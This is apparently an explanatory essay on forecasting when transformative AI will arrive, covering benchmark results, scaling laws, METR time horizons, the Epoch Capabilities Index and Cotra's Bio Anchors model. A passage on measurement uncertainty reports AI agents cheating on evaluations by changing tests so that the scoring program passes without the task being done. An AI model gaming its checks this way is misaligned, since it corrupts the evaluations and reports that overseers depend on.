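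| System | Pictures that met every constraint | Rating for appearance (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% | 4.61 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the descriptions | 33.0% | not given |
| Nano Banana Pro, the best image model | 23.9% | 5.08 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 5.51 |

GPT-Image-2.5 made the best-looking pictures of any system the researchers rated but met all the constraints about one time in seven. Astra, a general language model, made less attractive pictures but got many more of them right. It wrote a program that drew each scene, so it could calculate where the objects should go.

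The second row is another sign that much of the reasoning comes from language models. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the descriptions first, GPT-Image-2.5's score on tasks with a hidden calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model had worked out which numbers the dice should show. On tasks about space and perspective, which are harder to put into words, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

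These low scores aren't evidence that transformative AI is far off. Hu and colleagues chose descriptions that are difficult for current models, and the scores of OpenAI's image models have risen from 5.2 to 14.9 over four releases. An AI system could also do most office work without being able to draw 23 dice. Good generated images are likewise poor evidence that transformative AI is close. They would have arrived early either way, because the web supplied the examples and viewers tolerated the errors.

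### Language modelling

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results, one of several that researchers call scaling laws:

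loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly how every sentence will continue. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the right tokens rises from about 14% to 16%. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, so the example shows the shape of the law more reliably than the exact values.

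The loss is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show which ones the model has learned to predict. Many tokens are easy for any model, and many others are unpredictable. The gain of two percentage points from 100 times the computation is small, but it could come from the few tokens that require real skill, such as those in the last line of a long calculation.

The formula gave companies good reason to expect that larger models would keep getting better at prediction, so it counts against the hypothesis that progress would stop soon after GPT-3. But it doesn't show at what loss a model could run a project or do a scientist's job, so two people can accept the same scaling law and have median timelines 30 years apart. It also doesn't cover the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

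The breadth of language models is better evidence about AGI timelines than their loss, because most definitions of AGI describe a system that can do many kinds of work. Engineers used to build separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, each with its own training data. A single model now does all of these and writes programs, and Astra could write code to produce images that followed instructions better than those from specialised image models. Someone who expected every new ability to need its own AlphaFold, with a dedicated database and an exact score, should have revised their timeline substantially.

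### Whether models can learn on the job

A good employee needs more than breadth. In a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack the more basic ability to improve with practice. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten and found no way to make it better over time. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and learning what his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended.

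Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes become. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even after companies had collected more data on each job.

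Based on this argument, he made two forecasts that he would bet on at even odds. The first was that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expected AI to improve slowly at using computers because a system may have to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because there is no large collection of recorded computer work to train on. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that AI would handle jobs like the taxes by the end of 2026.

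An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he and Patel had few serious disagreements except over learning on the job. He gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this by the end of 2028. He expected AI programmers to speed up AI research so much that a discovery otherwise expected in 2032 would come years sooner. If he is right, the lack of on-the-job learning delays transformative AI only if AI needs that ability to do AI research. Patel's forecast makes more sense for someone who doubts that programming ability alone will speed up research that much.

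Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether AI was missing anything in principle. People seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and AI could do the same through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Current systems were worse than people at judging their own work and needed many more examples to learn from, but both weaknesses were a matter of degree and were shrinking. He also thought something other than learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, AI could not yet match a person who had three hours.

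By March 2026 Greenblatt had seen AI agents do months' worth of programming on a single project. The models had no permanent way to learn from the work, but the growing program, its tests and the agents' notes kept a record of what had worked. This is evidence that AI can complete very long tasks without learning as people do. It is weaker evidence against Patel, who had said that written summaries would be least adequate outside software engineering, in jobs where much of what a worker knows is never written down. Greenblatt also found that the agents were not very good at using his advice. Neither man's 2026 evidence includes an AI video editor that understands a channel better after six months, which the 2032 bet requires.

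### Code generation

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests AI systems on real problems reported in public software projects. The system is given the project's code and the problem report and tries to write a fix, which is then checked with hidden tests. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of the problems. By early 2026, the leading models were close to the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems screened by human programmers. These problems are easier than the original set, so comparing the two results somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

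In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so nobody can work out a true success rate from the published results. Differences of a few points near the top mean very little. But these faults can hardly explain all of the improvement in scores, since programmers had also come to rely on these systems in their daily work.

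Code, like protein folding, was a favourable field because a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains how much this helps. An AI agent can write tests, run its program, see what fails and try again until its budget runs out. It may make foolish mistakes, but the tests catch most of them. Companies can also train models on such work by rewarding programs that pass.

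Greenblatt finds in the post that AI does far better on work it can easily check for itself than on work that only its trainers can check. It does somewhat worse still on work that is hard for anyone to check. Apart from how easy the work is to check, it also matters how much the work depends on new ideas. An agent can build a large program by fixing one problem after another, but that approach is less useful when the whole design depends on a clever insight.

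He guessed that AI in March 2026 could complete half of the easily checked programming tasks that need no new ideas and take a person somewhere between a month and several years. Those tasks were around 20 times as long as METR had measured on its more varied set, and he had expected them to be about four times as long. The tasks would have to be much shorter for AI to complete 90% of them.

His own experiments show the contrast. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, then set AI agents to work on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. When he asked the agents to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised, they made between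 a few days' and just over a week's progress. They had few good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

These results and several models that beat his expectations led Greenblatt to raise his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. This more than reversed the cut he had made after GPT-5. The increase implies that he found the evidence roughly twice as probable if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. He didn't raise his probability further because AI still showed poor judgement in many fields, and its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

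Progress in code bears on timelines more directly than progress in images because AI researchers spend much of their time programming, so an AI that programs better might help them build the next one sooner. Greenblatt thinks AI can already take over some of this work, such as building internal tools and writing faster versions of a precisely specified experiment. But most research at AI companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to do. He therefore expects AI that excels at easily checked programming to speed up research moderately before something else holds researchers back.

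Programming is also a way of doing other work, as Astra's pictures show. When AI can turn an office task into a program with a checkable result, the task becomes more like those AI already does well. Forecasters who expect early dates tend to think that AI can handle much of the economy this way or that better judgement will follow soon. Someone who thinks most valuable work is hard to check would see even a perfect AI programmer as still far from transformative AI.

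### Robotics

Robotics shows how a shortage of data can slow progress. In 2019 OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. It succeeded 60% of the time, or 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a lack of data had held the work back, while other fields had plenty.

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard a hand grips a wet glass or how a shirt moves when someone folds it. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many laboratories assembled in 2023, contains over a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. A recorded attempt holds more information than a token, but Chinchilla alone trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Patel quotes the company Mechanize, which compared training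 agents to training GPT-4 on all the text available in digital form in 1980, which would be far too little however much computing power one had.

Researchers can create more data by having people steer robots by hand, but this happens in real time and each operator needs a robot. Simulation is cheaper, although skills learned there may fail when real objects bend, slip or break. Progress could also speed up suddenly once robots are good enough to sell, because they would collect data while they worked and that data would make the next ones better. Slow progress before then is therefore only weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

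The most informative test is whether a robot succeeds somewhere it has never been. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 controlling robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though they made frequent mistakes. In November 2025 the company Figure said that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Such a deployment can be useful, but repeating one job at one workstation doesn't show that a robot can work in unfamiliar places. Both reports come from companies with robots to sell, and both are too old to show what robots can't do in late 2026. For newer results, the most useful details are how many unfamiliar places the company tried and how often a person had to step in.

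Whether this matters depends on which event is being forecast. If robots can't fold laundry, that delays HLMI, which covers every task, but it has no bearing on Alexander's version of AGI, which covers only knowledge work, or on the Automated Coder milestone. The effect on transformative AI is less clear. Ten times faster economic growth would need factories, mines and power stations, but people could do some of the physical work while AI did the planning, and AI researchers might design better robots.

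Greenblatt's forecasts suggest how much physical work adds to timelines. He says a field has reached parity when losing all its human workers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity in AI research is early 2031. For parity across everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing, it is late 2034. Cotra's medians for similar milestones are early 2030 and mid-2032, although her broader milestone leaves out war. Both expect physical industry to follow AI research within a few years, which assumes that very capable AI would solve much of the data problem itself. Someone who expects robots to keep needing years of recorded practice should expect a longer gap.

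### How much each field should move a forecast

The last column of the table is a judgement. It applies to someone who had no firm expectations about these fields in 2020 and is now forecasting AI that can do most remote work. The updates for images, language and code overlap because progress in language models contributed to all three, so readers can't simply add them together.

| Field | What made progress possible | What the progress is evidence for | Strength of the update (judgement) |
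|---|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | A public database, a fixed target and an exact score | Learning can solve hard problems that have these advantages | Weak, towards earlier |
| Image generation | Captioned pictures from the web and forgiving viewers | Little that better language models don't already show | Very weak, towards earlier |
| Language modelling | Web text and more computation | One system can do many kinds of work | Strong on whether present methods can get there, moderate on the date |
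| Code generation | Tests that let AI check its own work | AI can finish long projects and may speed up AI research | Strong, towards earlier |
| Robotics | Simulation and data from human operators | Physical work is behind remote work | Close to none, but moderate towards later for events that need physical work |

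## Extrapolating measured capability

Judging the evidence field by field doesn't produce a date, so many forecasters take a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily for years and extend the trend until it reaches a level they think would be decisive. Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that ordinary benchmark scores don't work for this. Models soon get nearly full marks on a new test, researchers write a harder one, and the old and new scores can't be compared. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoid this problem by putting easy and hard tests on a single scale.

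### How METR measures a time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing an error in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

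These times come from more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and the team fitted a logistic curve to describe how each model's success rate falls:

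chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

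Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which means that the horizon takes a constant time to double. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
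| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The values for GPT-2 and o3 are from Kwa and colleagues, and those for the other models up to Opus 4.6 are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

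The table mixes results from several versions of the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but some still changed a good deal. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours.

METR changed the tasks again in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the newest results. The added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information and also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.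 The Astra figure is third-hand, so it deserves less weight than the rest of the series.

### From a horizon to a date

To extend the line, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

waiting time = log₂(target ÷ starting horizon) × doubling time

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one month of human work, or 167 hours. They cited the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outdo most experts who had a month to work would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They added that a new employee often becomes useful after about a month. Someone more demanding might choose a year of work, about 2,000 hours.

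A time horizon of 16 hours must double 3.4 times to reach a work-month and 7 times to reach a work-year. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Several later estimates are near four months, and the long series that began in 2019 gave seven months. The dates below count from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos.

| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
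|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 10 months: January 2027 | 14 months: May 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 20 months: November 2027 | 28 months: July 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

The dates span more than three years, although they all start from the same measurement. Someone who expects the decisive level in early 2027 and someone who expects it in 2030 may agree on everything METR has measured. They can make progress by arguing about whether a month of software work is enough for the event they have in mind, and which past period best predicts the future doubling time.

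Neither end of the range of doubling times is obviously right. The 89-day figure rests on few models, all from a period when companies were rapidly improving their training methods. The seven-month figure covers a longer period, but gives a lot of weight to models from before companies trained AI to work as agents. Kwa and colleagues thought that more training of AI as agents, and eventually the automation of AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while slower growth in computing power could hold it back. Forecasters who build quantitative models from these trends have to estimate how large such effects will be.

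Their own extrapolation shows how quickly a forecast can change. In 2025 their central estimate for one-month AI was mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. That interval accounted for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend. Extrapolating from Mythos with a four-month doubling time gives one-month AI in May 2027, before their interval begins. They had warned that the 2024 and 2025 trend alone would give a 50% chance of one-month AI by the end of 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend fitted to seven models.

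If Astra's horizon is a working week of 40 hours, a work-month is 2.1 doublings away. Counting from September 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028. These dates are close to those in the four-month column. We can't check the doubling time by comparing Mythos with Astra, because METR changed the tasks between them and the Mythos figure is only a minimum.

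### How uncertain the measurements are

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails enough of its tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee points out that this makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026 or the estimate was just high. When METR added Mythos in May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gained a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the true figure for Mythos was 32 hours, every date in the extrapolation moves one doubling time earlier.

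Cheating can affect the estimate even more. An agent may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by changing the test. METR's staff use software to help find such runs and then decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success. That is a difference of more than four and a half doublings, so the scoring decision had as much effect as a year and a half of progress. A forecaster who thinks the model could have done the work without cheating might choose a figure in between, but a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could.

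The human times are uncertain too. Nathan Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this sort of problem could matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which allows for uncertainty in how long each task takes. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

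The doubling time is more reliable because many errors affect all models alike. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would double and the line would have the same slope. A projected date also depends on the starting point, so it is less certain. A factor of 2.3 in the starting point is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months if horizons double every four months.

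An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Their faster work would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and recent progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### What the tasks leave out

Newman mainly objected that many readers took METR's study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. He thought the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Kwa and colleagues agree with much of this. They say that they forecast AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks, which isn't the same as AI that outdoes experts at any month-long task. Newman's case against aggressive forecasts is now weaker, because it relied on horizons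 doubling every seven months, and they have since doubled much faster.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were impressed by METR's tasks but saw no good reason to measure a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs for it. Human time does predict average success well, and in Kwa and colleagues' data it explained about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. But it predicts results on particular tasks poorly. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can be trusted with half of any two-hour job.

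After the Mythos result, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Mythos reached about four hours on the 80% chart. From there, a work-month is 5.4 doublings away instead of 3.4. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a work-month around the end of 2027 instead of in May.

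Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. If Mythos's curve passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at four, then β is 1, and the curve reaches 99% for tasks of just under ten minutes. That figure is extrapolated, and nobody has measured it. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects reliability at that level to follow a similar trend, but hasn't shown this.

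Time horizons at different reliability levels can also grow at different rates for a while. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A forecaster who followed only the 80% series would have seen almost no progress in that release.

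Marcus also notes that the chart covers only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If two fields double at the same rate and one is a hundred times behind, it will reach the other's current level after about 6.6 doublings, or just over two years at four months each. That delay is tolerable for a forecast of most remote work, but it would be far longer if the lagging field also doubled more slowly.

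Even within software, METR's tasks are unusually tidy. A computer can score them, they involve no other people, they rarely require conserving a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though performance on messier and tidier tasks improved at a similar rate. Even the messiest tasks in the set were tidier than much real work.

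The people METR timed also knew little about the projects. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI agents' performance was about what the contractors' times would predict. A job that takes a contractor 16 hours might take an experienced employee one to three hours. The shorter time is the relevant one for an employer estimating what an AI could take over from that employee.

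METR's November update includes work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the results. The results don't refute the trend on checkable tasks, but they show that someone whose timeline depends on AI choosing research directions can't simply read a date off METR's trend line, and nobody yet has a comparable line for judgement.

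### Horizons inside AI companies

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of how staff at AI companies use agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Predictions based on the trend were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required.

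The picture is different at lower reliability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These percentages are just enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. We place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draw a logistic curve through them for each month. This gives the following horizons.

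| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths in the data. But the October figure agrees with Naam's, and their slow growth fits his account. At 50% reliability, progress on real work was only a little slower than on METR's tasks. Agents became much better at long jobs, but their dependability on short ones did not improve much.

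That makes Naam's title too strong. His evidence does show that METR's horizon isn't the length of job a company can delegate without checking the result. For forecasting when unchecked work will be automated, growth in the horizon at 80% success or above matters more, and the OpenAI data are a reason to expect later dates. An agent that succeeds half the time may still help researchers a lot if they can discard its bad attempts.

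An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes that OpenAI staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff assigned harder tasks of the same length, OpenAI's success rates understate the progress. The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if no agent had improved.

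### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index also uses a logistic curve, but without timing people. It assumes that each model has a single capability score, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half of it right. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch collects models' scores on dozens of benchmarks and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores.

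Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 that shares no tests with it, if enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests that link the two. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, while a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, which in turn shows how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

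Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8 before. Its newer estimate is 14 points a year. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic also keeps an internal version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines it, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

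Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Five points take 7.5 months at 8 points a year and 4.3 months at 14, which are close to METR's old and new doubling times. This agreement is not a second piece of evidence that progress accelerated, because the rule comes from models that both organisations had scored. The index is more useful for checking individual results. In May, Marcus used it to point out that Mythos, which looked like a leap on METR's chart, was not far off the ECI trend.

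Points on the index don't translate directly into ability at jobs or research. The scale has no natural zero, so Astra's 167 doesn't make it a third more capable than GPT-4. If a model gains ten points, we can use the benchmarks' slopes to calculate how much better it should do on them. To learn how much the gain helps an accountant or a chemist, somebody has to test models on accounting or chemistry. Epoch has tried this with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

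A forecaster can extend the ECI line, which reaches 200 in early 2029 at 14 points a year. But she can't tell whether a score of 200 is far short of transformative AI or well past it. METR's time horizons make the target easier to imagine, since most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in a month. She could convert ECI points into time horizons to make them meaningful, but her forecast is then open to all the doubts about time horizons.

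### What a saturated benchmark shows

In 2025 and 2026, several tests went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The figures below are from Epoch and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests.

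| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | below 5% (March 2025) | above 80% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | under 6 months |

These results are evidence of how fast AI is advancing. As late as October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, called it striking that the best score on FrontierMath as a whole had risen from about 10% to 25% that year. Someone who predicted then that Tier 4 would remain unsolved until 2030 was wrong by more than three years, and should suspect that other forecasts based on the same reasoning are also too slow.

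How long models take to go from 5% to 95% on a test still depends heavily on how its makers built it. In the ECI formula, that rise requires a gain in points equal to 5.9 divided by the test's slope. If the problems are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, perhaps 0.4, and the rise takes 15 points, or about a year at the present rate. If they range from easy to extremely hard, the slope might be 0.1, and the rise takes 59 points, or four years. Models improve equally fast in both cases, so the faster rise on the steep test mostly shows that its problems are close in difficulty.

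Low scores on a new test are an equally poor guide to how far away AGI is, because test makers, like those of GenOlympiad, look for problems that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues note that some even throw out the questions models can already answer. Once models do well on such a test, the makers look for something else that models can't do. Newman gives the early example of a reading comprehension test on which language models had beaten people by 2018, while still being useless for most tasks.

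The conditions of the test can matter as much as the model. On the day Astra came out, it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. For a trend, only the 62.7% can be compared with the 0.5% from March. FrontierMath scores are also hard to compare, because the early Tier 4 score came from the version used before June 2026, when Epoch corrected the test after finding errors in 42% of all its problems.

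Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer separate them, as happened with single proteins in the CASP contest. A model slightly better than Astra and one ten times better would both score close to 100% on Tier 4. The forecaster then needs a harder test or a different kind of test, such as Hong's office tasks, on which the best models still fall short.

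## Defending a date with a quantitative model

A trend line needs only a starting level, a rate and a target. Forecasters who also allow for a slowdown in spending, or for AI that speeds up its own development, have more numbers than they can combine in their heads, so they build a model.

A model makes a date easier to criticise. If someone says "2039, on gut feeling", other people can only agree or disagree. Suppose they say instead that the largest training run grows threefold a year, and that AGI needs a million times as much computation as the largest run so far. That also gives 2039, but now a critic can check the growth rate against what companies spend. Someone who thinks the million should be a billion can work out that this adds about six years.

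The model can't show whether a million is the right input. When nobody has measured an input, a date calculated from it is also a guess, but pages of arithmetic can make the date look better supported than the input. A model also doesn't account for anything its makers left out.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra's 2020 draft report, commonly known as Bio Anchors, estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. The estimate uses four inputs: the amount of computation required with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computation, and how much developers will spend. Cotra measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

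Nobody knew the first input, so she estimated it by comparison with biology. She supposed that a human-level system would need about 10^16 FLOP per second to run. As Astral Codex Ten explains, she then assumed about 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives a model with 10^15 parameters, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. She used past machine learning results to estimate how many training examples such a model would need.

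The cost of each example depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word that takes a moment, and for running a company it could take years. Cotra therefore made three versions of the estimate, with short, medium and long horizons. (These horizons describe training, unlike METR's, which describe what a finished model can do.)

She added three other comparisons. One is based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another assumes the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last is based on the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

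| Comparison | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Time for better algorithms to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years |

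She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the six applied. The combined distribution has a median of about 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3's training compute.

On the other side of the comparison is what a developer can buy:

affordable computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

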